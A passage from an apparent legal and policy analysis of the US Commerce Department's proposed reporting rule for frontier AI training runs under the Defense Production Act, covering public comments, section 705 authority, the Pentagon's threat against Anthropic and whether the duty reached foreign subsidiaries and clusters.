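BIS chose quarterly notices to get timely information and give companies a predictable schedule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted annual reports. CCIA and SIIA would have accepted one or two a year, and CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer BIS's questions. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year and more time to respond.

Others thought even quarterly notices could come too late. If Larkfield had decided on 16 April to train a different model, it would not have had to tell BIS until 15 July. A cluster just large enough to be reportable can perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so the company could have planned, started and finished the run before then. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024) warned that companies might time risky runs to begin just after a report. It wanted companies to notify BIS of any unplanned run promptly,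 for example within a business week.

Dangerous abilities can also appear without a new large training run. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, proposed a five-day deadline for reporting major capability improvements with imminent implications for national defense. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, proposed a one-week deadline for reporting unforeseen behavior. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended that BIS request extra reports between the quarterly ones.

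These proposals are compatible with some of what the companies wanted. With a six-month planning period, two notices a year would still have covered every month, and a short deadline for reporting unexpected developments could have made up for the longer interval between notices. Annual notices would have left half the year uncovered unless BIS also required companies to report their plans further ahead.

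### Is computing power a good measure of danger?

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, called computing power a poor measure of risk because a fairly harmless model could use a great deal of it while a more dangerous one stayed under the threshold. The center wanted BIS to base its thresholds on performance, as the government's AI Safety Institute had done in draft guidance on misuse.

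MIRI accepted much of this criticism. It noted that developers can improve a model after pretraining with relatively little extra computing, or let it use more computing when it answers a question, as OpenAI had done with its o1 model. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance, which MIRI estimated was halving roughly every eight months. If that rate had held from October 2024 to December 2026, performance that once took 10^26 operations would have taken about 10^25, an almost tenfold drop. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, which is consistent with this trend.

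MIRI nevertheless considered computing power the best measure available, and the Center for AI Policy supported it as an interim threshold. The main reason to use it is that BIS wanted to hear about models up to six months before training, when a developer could estimate how many operations a model would use but had no performance to measure. BIS could ask about the model's abilities once the company had tested it. A performance threshold would work better as an additional trigger, for models that turn out to be dangerous despite a small training run.

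BIS planned to update the technical conditions, but commenters disagreed about the direction. MIRI expected that BIS might have to lower the thresholds as algorithms improved. Mozilla (2024), the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, wanted a review at least every six months so that the rule would not spread to smaller developers. BIS wrote that updates might limit the number of companies covered, which suggests that it was considering raising the thresholds. Higher thresholds would have kept the paperwork down but missed more of the efficient models that worried MIRI.

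Chaudhry objected more specifically to the cluster threshold, suggesting that 10^19 operations per second might be more appropriate than 10^20. At its theoretical maximum, a 10^19 cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 116 days, a little over a quarter of a year.

### Keeping the reports secret

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and promised to treat all of it as confidential under section 705(d) of the DPA. That provision bars the government from disclosing it unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense.

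Several commenters were alarmed by the plan to use email, which could be hacked despite the ban on disclosure. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment does little good if the password is in another email in the same inbox. It suggested a secure portal like one that the government already used for software suppliers, while the Center for AI Policy recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform. BIS could have adopted either for the detailed answers, because its proposal required email only for the notices and the statements of no activity and left the method for sending answers to later instructions. But even a short notice could have revealed an unannounced training run to anyone who broke into the inbox.

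CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wanted BIS to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether it would. According to Bullock, OpenAI asked BIS to use the information only for the purpose given in the order, which was to ensure the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI.

Some other commenters wanted BIS to share the information more widely. IAPS wanted BIS to develop criteria for passing safety-critical information to other organizations. MIRI proposed three levels of confidentiality, with the strictest for secrets about algorithms, and thought the AI Safety Institute should probably see the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Mozilla wanted BIS to share what it learned about cyber threats with other developers, including open-source ones. MIRI's levels are probably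 the most practical approach, since the experts who can interpret a biological weapons test don't need to know how the developer trained the model.

### Requests for more detail

The text of the January 2024 survey does not appear to be public, but SIIA's comments imply that BIS used it to ask about performance benchmarks, the role of outside evaluators and whether companies would pause development or deployment. SIIA wanted more room to explain some answers but fewer questions overall, and warned that too much data would overwhelm BIS.

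The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that it needed test results to judge whether the defense industry could rely on a model and to prepare for adversaries who might use one. In the bureau's press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler described the aim as identifying "capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research".

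Chaudhry thought summaries of tests would not be enough for this. He gave the example of 100 biologists testing whether a model helps make a weapon. The model might improve their chances by 10 percent on average, while ten of them found a way to improve theirs by 20 percent. A report with only the average would leave out the result that matters most, so he wanted companies to send the raw data, along with anonymous profiles of the testers.

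A company might also leave out bad news. Chaudhry, Palisade Research and IAPS all proposed a way for employees to contact BIS directly, and Palisade wanted BIS to interview some of them every quarter. The proposed rule included no such channel, so BIS would have depended mostly on what each company chose to tell it.

MIRI pointed out that none of the four required topics dealt specifically with clusters, even though the order required owners to report each cluster's location and computing power. It wanted a fifth topic covering the location, purpose and security of clusters. BIS could have asked about this anyway because the list was open-ended, but a later administration could have stopped asking.

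Mozilla's most pressing concern was that the proposed rule did not make clear who had to report. BIS did not define when a company "plans" a training run, and Mozilla asked whether a start-up's idea for a run it could not yet afford would count. Mozilla also asked about an American programmer who contributes in her free time to an open-source model that eventually passes the threshold. She is a covered person because she is a US citizen, but she may not know who runs the project or what they plan to do next. BIS's definition of a company included "any other organized group of persons", which could describe such a project, but BIS did not explain which members would have to report.

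Few of these commenters opposed reporting itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called the proposal valuable and "thoughtfully limited in scope" in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). Bullock found that none of the leading AI developers that commented objected to the basic idea of regular, mandatory reports.

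## Was the Defense Production Act a sound basis for the duty?

The DPA clearly lets the government demand information from companies. Critics of the 2023 order doubted that the government could use this power to learn about the safety of AI models, or to demand reports every quarter. Both doubts were reasonable, but BIS probably had the better legal argument as long as it required only reports.

### What is left of a Korean War statute

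Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 so that President Harry Truman could direct industrial production for the Korean War. Congress ended some of the Act's most significant powers in 1953 but had renewed the Act more than 50 times by 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950, Before Passage of P.L. 113-172*.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that three of the Act's original seven titles remain in force. Under Title I, the president can make companies put defense orders ahead of other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III provides subsidies, loans and purchase commitments to expand production. Title VII contains other powers, including antitrust protection for agreements between companies and, in section 705, the power to collect information.

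These powers serve the "national defense", a term Congress has repeatedly widened. According to *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, the term covered military and atomic energy operations in 1950. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the September 2001 attacks.

### What section 705 allows

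Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, allows the president to obtain information, require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony. He may use these powers "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" on "any person" when he thinks it necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. That wording sets no nationality limit and leaves open how far abroad the powers reach.

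Congress set two conditions that must be met before the government uses this power. A competent official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

Another sentence states that the power "includes the authority to obtain information in order to perform industry studies" of whether American industry can support the national defense. The *Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2003* (U.S. Congress, 2003) added it on 19 December 2003, under the heading "Clarification of Presidential Authority". The Commerce Department had asked for this change. In *Statement of Karan K. Bhatia*, Bhatia (2003) told a Senate committee that the department already used section 705 for such studies and wanted a "slight amendment" to make its authority explicit. The department was then studying parachutes,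 batteries for munitions, shipbuilders' subcontractors, and textiles and clothing.

This history supports both sides. Commerce had been conducting studies under the general wording for years, which suggests that the 2003 sentence gives an example of the power rather than limiting it. But when Commerce told Congress how it used the power, it described studies of whole industries and nothing like a permanent reporting system for one technology.

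Section 705 allows a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, but only for people who willfully fail to comply. In 1992, Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 to $10,000. If someone defies a subpoena (a legal demand for documents or testimony), the government can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Section 705 doesn't cap that punishment, so a large company that defied the court could have lost far more than $10,000.

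Section 705(d) protects a company's information from disclosure if the president considers it confidential or the company asks for confidentiality. An official who willfully leaks that information faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that refuses to provide it. The Freedom of Information Act exempts records that certain other statutes protect, so the U.S. Chamber of Commerce may already have had the exemption it requested. However, the president has delegated the power to make exceptions for the national defense to the head of BIS, who could therefore have published a company's answers.

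### From the president to BIS

Congress gave the power to the president, so BIS needed a chain of delegation. President Barack Obama supplied most of it in *Executive Order 13603* (2012). In section 104 he told the Secretary of Commerce to analyze whether industry could support the national defense. In section 802 he delegated most Title VII powers to the agencies carrying out the order and let them delegate further. The secretary then passed the power to BIS, which issued regulations on its survey procedures in 2015.

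The one weakness was in BIS's power to issue subpoenas. When Obama listed the functions for which agencies could use them, he included priority orders, production subsidies and reports on arms deals, but not the industry analyses in section 104. A company resisting a subpoena could have argued that BIS had no power to issue it. BIS could have replied that the list begins with "shall include" and so isn't complete. The omission would not have affected the criminal penalty for ignoring a regulation, and Biden could have fixed it with one sentence in a new order.

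Obama's order is still the main source of these delegations, and Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) calls it the government's "operating manual" for the DPA. Trump amended it on 13 March 2026, but the White House's *Executive Order No. 14391. Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* changes the section on energy supplies, not the delegation to Commerce.

BIS routinely uses section 705. About 28,000 respondents spend an estimated 308,000 hours a year on its mandatory surveys, according to a 2025 notice in the Federal Register. The 5,000 hours that BIS expected from AI companies would have added less than 2 percent. These surveys have attracted little controversy. BIS received only two public comments on its survey regulations before finalizing them, and one was largely about insurance law (Federal Register, 2015).

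### The government's argument

In the proposed rule, BIS had to connect reports on AI models to the defense industry. It began with products that already used AI, such as aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software. BIS said dual-use foundation models could make these products work in more environments and respond better to surprises. It also said other countries were adding such models to their own forces, so American defense companies would have to use them too to remain competitive.

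From this, BIS drew a separate reason for each kind of question:

- The government had to be ready to make sure that defense companies could get these models, so it needed to know who was building them or had the hardware to do so. It could then decide whether to stimulate development.
- An unreliable model in a weapon could cause injury or death, so the government needed to know how developers had trained and tested their models.
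- An enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected model, so the government needed to know about security.
- Hostile states or terrorists could use the models to develop weapons, so the government needed to know about dangerous abilities in order to prepare the defense industry.

The first three reasons resemble those for an ordinary industrial survey. A government that buys batteries for munitions also wants to know how many companies make them and whether the batteries work. The fourth reason is less direct, because it concerns the model as a possible threat rather than something the military might buy. BIS linked this reason to the DPA by explaining that the results would show whether the defense industry needed new investment to counter the threat.

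The evidence was weaker than the argument. The sources that BIS cited in the Federal Register were mostly company announcements and marketing pages about specialized systems, such as software that flies drones. None showed a defense company depending on a general model trained with close to 10^26 operations. BIS wrote only that such models "could" improve military products, though it could hardly be expected to have proof before conducting a survey meant to find out how useful the industry is.

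### Is AI safety a matter of defense production?

Mehra doesn't think the Defense Production Act was a sound basis for the duty. The Act lets presidents collect information only to administer it, and Mehra takes its purpose to be supplying the goods and services that defense needs. AI was not in short supply, with more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after Biden signed the order. Mehra also quotes the order's concerns about fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and the labeling of AI-generated content, which have little to do with defense.

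But many of those concerns come from the order's general statements of policy. Section 4.2(a) itself mentions national defense in its stated aim. A court would probably have focused more on that aim and BIS's reasons than on the order's language about jobs.

Mehra's reading of the DPA would also rule out several ways presidents have used it. In Mehra's view, Trump exceeded the Act when he used it to keep meat-processing plants open during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Biden did so when he used it to speed up baby formula production. A court could accept this narrow reading, but that would depart from how presidents of both parties have understood the law.

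The National Taxpayers Union makes a broader attack in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, which urges Congress to reconsider the Act. The group argues that the Congress of 1950 almost certainly did not intend to give presidents control over technologies like AI, and that the link between AI and national defense was "incredibly limited". It cited a $5 million prize for an AI model that could match a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad as evidence that dangerous abilities were far off. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025, which weakens this part of the argument.

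The point about 1950 is stronger, but Congress wrote the Act in general terms and has since extended it to critical infrastructure, which it defines to include systems "whether physical or cyber-based" that are vital to the country. An unfinished chatbot fits that definition less easily than a power grid does, but BIS did not need it to fit, because it relied on the model's possible use by the defense industry.

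Early critics claimed that the DPA covers only production, or that the government needed a national emergency to use it. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, gave the main reply, calling both claims "legally dubious." Section 705 does not mention an emergency. IEEPA, the basis for the cloud rules, does require one, which may be why some critics thought the DPA did too.

### Can an industrial study continue indefinitely?

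The Institute for Law & AI was less comfortable with the duty's duration. Previous BIS surveys had each described an industry at one point in time, and the bureau had last assessed the AI industry in 1994. A duty to report on an "ongoing basis" was unusual, and the institute thought such an aggressive peacetime use of section 705 raised troubling questions about executive power.

It cited President George H. W. Bush, who wrote in 1992 that collecting industrial data through section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of American business owners and workers. According to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Statement Signing Defense Production Act Amendments* (1992), Bush was writing about only one new database. He told agencies not to use subpoenas or other intrusive techniques for it without his approval, but said they could still use section 705 for other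 programs.

Section 705 also supports BIS on this point. It lets the president require "reports" and "the keeping of such records" by regulation, and a regulation normally applies until an agency changes it. In Executive Order 13603, Obama told agencies to assess the country's industrial and technological base "on an ongoing basis". An executive order can't expand a statute, but this one shows that the idea of continuous assessment was more than a decade old when Biden used it.

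Federal paperwork law adds a practical limit by requiring BIS to renew the approval for its surveys at least every three years. These renewals would have given companies regular chances to object, but would not have set an end date for the reporting.

BIS had a weaker legal basis for its open-ended questions. Section 705 requires a defined scope and purpose, but BIS had left its list of topics open. A company might have refused to answer a question about its finances, for example, by arguing that BIS had never defined an inquiry that included them. BIS could have avoided this by writing a statement of scope and purpose for each set of questions, as it does for ordinary surveys.

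The government's AI Safety Institute was already testing some models under voluntary agreements, so companies could also have complained about duplication. But BIS would not have learned from those tests about training planned for the next six months. BIS's survey regulations also allow it to ask for data that another agency has but BIS cannot get.

### Did Congress have to decide?

Mehra's other main argument is that a decision this important belonged to Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts hesitate to read unclear statutes as giving the executive branch powers of vast economic or political significance. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court limited the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate carbon emissions from power plants.

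In January 2025 Mehra called it "not inconceivable" that courts would apply the doctrine to an executive order. That now looks more likely, because the Supreme Court has since struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, writes that the Court used the doctrine to do so.

The reporting duty was tiny by comparison, since BIS expected it to affect at most 15 companies. Mehra gave no figure for the cost and relied on the possibility that disclosure might delay products. Mehra also cited the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024 as evidence of political significance, but even if AI as a whole is a major question, a questionnaire about it is not necessarily one.

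Mehra also draws on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Bill Clinton had based on a broadly worded procurement statute. Mehra reads the case as requiring a president to show a clear connection, or "nexus", between an order and the purposes of the statute behind it. BIS's argument about the defense industry looks like an attempt to show such a connection.

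Mehra concedes at the end of the brief that courts would probably defer to Trump if he required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Mehra would even let a president require developers to evaluate their models and train them to counter hostile uses, such as cyberattacks on defense networks. That is more intrusive than Biden's duty, which required no testing. The disagreement is therefore more about the reasons a president gives and the questions he asks than about whether the DPA can ever support mandatory disclosure.

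Companies might also have objected under the First Amendment, because a mandatory report is compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not require social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. BIS's questions were mostly factual and the answers were confidential, so this argument would have been harder to win. It would have been strongest against questions about a company's opinion of its model's risks.

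No court seems to have ruled on any of these objections. Nobody had sued when the Institute for Law & AI first analyzed the order, before BIS proposed its rule. After reading the public comments on the proposal, the Institute thought a lawsuit was unlikely. Even SIIA, which objected to many details, supported the order's aims and accepted BIS's role under the DPA. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation called the proposal an abuse of the Act, but opponents normally have to wait for a final rule before they can challenge it in court, and BIS never issued one.

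### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, which did not allow the military to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms.

Hegseth wanted a product, not information, so he did not need section 705 for this. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, concluded from the available reporting that the threat was probably based on Title I, and called this an "enormous escalation" from Biden's reporting requirement.

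The government often uses Title I to have its orders filled first. It could use that power to get faster access to the same Claude that other customers buy. Under Title I, the president can also make a company accept a contract and can allocate services on conditions he chooses. These broader powers are largely untested. James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, doubts that they clearly cover products a company does not ordinarily supply.

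The legal question would therefore have depended on what Hegseth wanted. If he wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, the government could have argued that it was ordering an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could have answered that it sold no such product to anyone. If he wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions, the result would have looked much more like a new product. Requiring that retraining would also have raised a more serious First Amendment problem than reporting does, because Anthropic might have had to build a model expressing values the company rejected.

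Title I and section 705 carry the same maximum criminal penalties, according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. But a company that answers a section 705 questionnaire can keep selling the same product to the same customers on the same terms.

No DPA order against Anthropic seems to have followed. The threat still weakens the claim that advanced AI has little connection to national defense, since the Pentagon evidently wanted one of these models enough to consider forcing its maker to supply it. BIS lacked this kind of evidence in 2024. But the episode also gives some support to critics of Biden's order. As Rozenshtein points out, Biden's use of the DPA made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all.

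### How far section 705 could go

In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration considered a broader use of government power: a review system that would give officials early access to new models. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, thought the DPA was an unlikely basis for making such reviews mandatory. They described Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions to help administer the Act, and saw its power to gather information mainly as a way to find weak points in supply chains.

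A reasonable reading of section 705 gives these results:

| Demand on a developer | Does section 705 support it? |
|---|---|
| Answer a single survey | Yes |
| Report every quarter on training, security and existing test results | Probably |
| Keep records of the computing used in training | Probably |
| Let officials inspect a data center | Probably, for a defined inquiry |
| Run new safety tests | Doubtful |
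| Give officials the model to test | Doubtful |
| Wait for approval before training | No |

It is doubtful that section 705 could be used to require new tests, because it is about obtaining information, and a company that has never run a test has no results to give. BIS surveys do sometimes make companies produce something new, such as a sales forecast. But a forecast might take an afternoon, while a serious test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons can require dozens of specialists.

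It is less clear whether the DPA gives the government access to the model. Section 705 allows the government to inspect "property", and officials could argue that a model's weights are property. But testing what a model can do goes well beyond looking at it, and Ball and Frazier doubt that the DPA lets the government compel disclosure of a model.

Section 705 could not support an approval requirement, because it lets the government forbid only withholding information and leaking it. A company could have reported a dangerous plan in full and started training the next day. The "backdoor licensing regime" that the National Taxpayers Union warned of would have needed another source of legal authority.

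Title I is the only part of the DPA that might provide a basis for licensing AI training. The Institute for Law & AI describes a theory under which the government would allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its conditions, or order other developers to prioritize different work. The institute considers this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act, and unlikely. It thinks a full licensing system would almost certainly require a new law.

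## Did the duty follow an American developer to a foreign cluster?

The rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 would have covered an American company's training runs in any country, because it applied to "covered U.S. persons" without limiting where they trained. The clearest way to avoid the reporting duty would have been to train through a foreign subsidiary, which the rule did not name. BIS never finalized the rule, so no court decided whether section 705 reaches that far, and BIS never had to work out how to check a report about a foreign data center.

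### What the proposed rule covered

The text in the Federal Register required a covered US person to notify BIS of "conducting any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. Neither this trigger nor the one for clusters mentions where the machines are. BIS defined "United States" as the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories, but the term mattered only for deciding who was covered. The definition of a covered US person is nearly the same as the one for a US person in the cloud rules: citizens, lawful permanent residents, entities organized under American law "(including foreign branches)", and individuals located in the United States.

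A foreign branch is an office abroad that is legally part of the company. If Larkfield, the invented California company, opened an office in Oslo without forming a Norwegian company, that office would legally be Larkfield. BIS did not need to mention branches, but its mention of them is hard to reconcile with a duty that applied only within the United States.

BIS's wording has a precedent in export control law, which already applies to work abroad. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* compares the cloud rules' version to the definition there. The Institute for Law & AI explains that US persons need a license to support certain weapons programs or the production of certain chips in China, and that support includes any employment they know may help. An American engineer may therefore need a US license to work at a Chinese chip factory.

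The broad reading also fits BIS's aim of making these models available to the defense industry, because a model that Larkfield trains in Norway is as useful to the Pentagon as one it trains in Texas.

### The order and the 2024 survey

The 2023 order had no such definition. It imposed the duty on companies of any nationality, which was broad enough to cover an American company's training run in Norway. BIS later described covered US persons as all the US persons subject to section 4.2(a). BIS evidently thought the order applied to Americans and chose not to pursue anyone else.

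Without the survey's questions, we can only guess whether it covered training abroad. If BIS copied the order's wording into the questions, an American company would have had to report its foreign training runs.

### An American company in Norway

Suppose Larkfield rents a cluster from a Norwegian company and trains its model there. Larkfield is a California company, so it has to notify BIS. Some of BIS's questions would be awkward to answer, because Larkfield would have to describe the physical security of a building it does not own. It would have 30 days to answer, the same as for a run in Texas. A careful company would make sure the lease gave it a right to this information.

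Nothing changes if Larkfield's Oslo branch signs the lease. But a subsidiary that Larkfield sets up under Norwegian law is not a covered US person, even if it trains the model. BIS named foreign branches and left out foreign subsidiaries, and a court would probably treat the omission as deliberate, since BIS had drawn the same line for cloud providers earlier that year. American regulators can cover foreign subsidiaries when they want to. Since 2012, for example, US sanctions on Iran have applied to foreign companies that Americans own or control.

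Whether a company counted as a US person depended on where it was incorporated, regardless of where it did business. In the cloud rules, the last category of US person is "any person located in the United States", which can include a company. BIS added the word "individual" in brackets in the reporting rule, which removed companies from that category. A developer incorporated in the Cayman Islands would therefore have fallen outside the definition even if its headquarters and all its engineers were in San Francisco, although each engineer would have been covered.

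### American engineers at foreign laboratories

An American citizen working for a French AI company in Paris would have been a covered US person. So would a French citizen working in the same company's New York office, or checking on a training run while at a conference in Boston. The rule would have required any of them who was "conducting" the run to notify BIS.

This reading would have extended the rule to almost every large foreign developer, because most of them probably employ at least one American. BIS would have asked the engineer about the employer's weights, security and test results. By answering, the engineer could have broken a confidentiality agreement or a trade secrets law. An engineer who willfully refused could have been prosecuted in the United States under section 705.

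BIS almost certainly did not intend to make individual employees report. It expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies, and did not count employees in that estimate. The more natural reading is that the company conducts a training run and its engineers each do part of the work. An American who founded the French company and decided what it trained would have been a harder case.

The Supreme Court faced a similar question about a racketeering law that applies to people who "conduct" the affairs of a criminal enterprise. In *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1993), it held that a person must take some part in directing those affairs to be covered. Under that test, a junior engineer who only watches for hardware failures would not be covered, though the head of a training team might be. A court would not have to read a reporting rule the same way.

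BIS's draft also defined "knowledge", using the same export control definition as the cloud rules, but never used the word in the duties themselves. Perhaps an earlier version covered only people who knew that a run would pass the threshold. BIS could have solved part of the problem by adding that requirement, and the rest by stating that employees need not report their employer's runs.

### When a parent and a subsidiary share a run

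BIS did not define "conducting" either, which matters most for companies with staff in several countries, such as Google. Google, an American company, bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own AI research team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, whose researchers in London and California work on the same Gemini models. Google would have had to report a Gemini training run that it conducted jointly with the British company, but the rule would not have covered a run that the British company conducted alone.

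Google would probably have had to report, because its own staff do so much of the work. The best guide may be *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), an environmental case about who had to pay for cleaning up a polluted chemical plant. The Supreme Court held that a parent company is responsible if it runs the plant itself, which the Court described as managing, directing or conducting the operations related to pollution. A parent is not responsible merely because it owns and controls a subsidiary.

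Under this test, the name on the lease would matter fairly little in Larkfield's case. If engineers in California write the training code, start the run and decide when to stop it, Larkfield is conducting the run, whoever rents the machines. Larkfield would have a much better case for not reporting if the Norwegian subsidiary had its own engineers and budget, made its own decisions, and merely licensed the finished model to its parent.

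So a company could not have avoided the reporting duty just by registering a company in Oslo. It would have had to move the people who run the training. If it also wanted to avoid the argument about individuals, it would have had to choose people who were not US citizens or permanent residents. Few leading American developers could do that quickly, though it would have been easier for a company that already had a large, independent laboratory abroad.

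### Does a company possess a cluster that it rents?

The duty to report clusters applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. A company that buys a cluster acquires it, but it is less clear whether a company that rents one comes into possession of it. A tenant possesses a rented house for the length of the lease, but a hotel guest usually does not possess the hotel.

Cloud contracts fall somewhere between the two. A developer that rents part of a data center by the hour and never sees the machines looks like a hotel guest. One that takes a whole building for five years, has its own staff on site and decides who may enter looks more like a tenant. A company might also be "developing" a cluster if it helps design one that someone else will own.

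Whether a tenant counted as possessing a cluster would rarely have mattered in the United States, because if the developer did not have to report the cluster, its American owner would have. A Norwegian owner had no such duty, so BIS would have received a report on the cluster only if the American tenant counted as possessing it. BIS could still have asked Larkfield about the cluster after receiving notice of a training run, but Larkfield would have had no notice to send if it was not training a large model there.

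### The two proposals side by side

The table below shows who would have reported a training run if both this rule and the cloud rules had taken effect. It assumes the run was large enough for both and the model met the cloud rules' test for dangerous abilities. An American cloud is a provider incorporated in the United States, and a foreign cloud is one incorporated elsewhere that does not resell American computing.

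| Developer | Machines | Location | Report from a developer? | Report from the cloud provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company or its foreign branch | American cloud | Anywhere | Yes | No |
| American company or its foreign branch | Foreign cloud | Anywhere | Yes | No |
| American company or its foreign branch | Its own cluster | Anywhere | Yes | No provider |
| American company's foreign subsidiary | American cloud | Anywhere | Only if the parent also conducts the run | Yes |
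| American company's foreign subsidiary | Foreign cloud | United States | Only if the parent also conducts the run | Unclear |
| American company's foreign subsidiary | Foreign cloud | Abroad | Only if the parent also conducts the run | No |
| Unrelated foreign company | American cloud | Anywhere | No | Yes |
| Unrelated foreign company | Foreign cloud | United States | No | Unclear |
| Unrelated foreign company | Foreign cloud | Abroad | No | No |

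In this table, the location of the machines could affect the answer only if a foreign cloud provider has a data center in the United States. Such a provider might count as a "person located in the United States" under the cloud rules.

A foreign subsidiary counts as a foreign person, so an American cloud provider would have had to report the subsidiary's training run, but not the parent's. If the subsidiary had rented from a foreign provider instead, neither proposal would have required a report, unless the parent was involved enough to be conducting the run itself.

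American cloud companies also tend to run their foreign data centers through local subsidiaries, which BIS had excluded from the cloud rules. If Larkfield's Norwegian subsidiary contracted with an American provider's Irish subsidiary, it would legally be a foreign company using a foreign cloud. Two American companies could have arranged a very large training run this way without either having to report it, at least if the engineers were outside the United States.

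BIS could have closed most of this gap by making American parents report on the companies they control. The Commerce Department already requires similar reports in its surveys of foreign investment, where American companies must describe the finances and operations of foreign businesses in which they hold at least 10 percent of the votes. Congress wrote a separate statute to authorize those surveys.

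### Can Congress regulate Americans abroad?

A country may generally make laws for its own nationals wherever they are. The leading American case on this also involved a demand for information. In the 1920s the US government served subpoenas on Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive who had moved to France, to testify in a criminal trial over the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. He did not come, and a court fined him $60,000 for contempt.

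The Supreme Court upheld the fines in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). Blackmer was still a citizen, so the United States kept its authority over him, including the power to call him home as a witness. The Court added that Congress clearly has the power to pass statutes that apply to citizens abroad, so whether a particular statute does depends on what it means.

Congress could therefore require an American company to report a training run in Norway, which is much less intrusive than requiring someone to cross the Atlantic to testify. It is less certain that section 705 imposed such a requirement, because it covers "any person" without mentioning foreign countries, while the statute behind Blackmer's subpoenas expressly covered Americans abroad.

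### Does "any person" include people abroad?

American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. One reason is to avoid accidental conflicts with foreign laws. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors sued an Australian bank under an American securities fraud law over shares they had bought in Australia. Although that law also applied to "any person", the Supreme Court held that it did not cover their purchases.

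American nationality is not enough to overcome the presumption. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), a US citizen working in Saudi Arabia accused an American employer of discrimination. The Court held that the main federal law against job discrimination did not apply there. Congress changed that law within the year and extended it to foreign companies that American employers control.

In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court set out the analysis in two steps. A judge first looks for a clear sign that Congress meant the statute to apply abroad. If there is none, the judge identifies the statute's "focus", roughly the conduct it regulates or the interests it protects. The government can still apply the statute if the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States, even if other conduct occurred abroad.

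BIS would probably have lost on the first step. When Congress rewrote the export control statute in 2018, it authorized controls on certain activities of US persons "wherever located", but section 705 has no such phrase. The DPA defines national defense to include military assistance to "any foreign nation", but that definition concerns whom the United States may help and doesn't indicate who has to answer questions.

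The second step looks much better for BIS. Section 705 is about giving information to the government. Larkfield would write its report in California, using records and employees there, and send it to Washington. Any failure to report would also take place in the United States. The training would happen in Norway, but BIS would not be regulating it, since BIS could neither forbid nor delay it. BIS already asks manufacturers about their supply chains in its ordinary surveys, and many of those chains must run through other countries.

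Larkfield could argue that the focus is narrower, because the sentence in section 705 about industry studies refers to the capabilities of "the United States industrial base", and a data center in Norway is not obviously part of that base. BIS could reply that the capability belongs to Larkfield, which owns the weights and could supply the model to an American defense company. BIS's argument is probably stronger, but it is untested.

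The case for applying the duty gets weaker as more of the facts move abroad. A branch in Oslo poses little problem, because the company's headquarters are still in California. But for an American engineer in Paris, the employer, the records and the training run are all in France. Congress could reach that engineer, as it reached Blackmer, but BIS would have had trouble showing that Congress had done so in section 705. The presumption against extraterritoriality therefore supports reading the rule as a duty on companies, which is also the more sensible reading.

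### Checking a report about machines abroad

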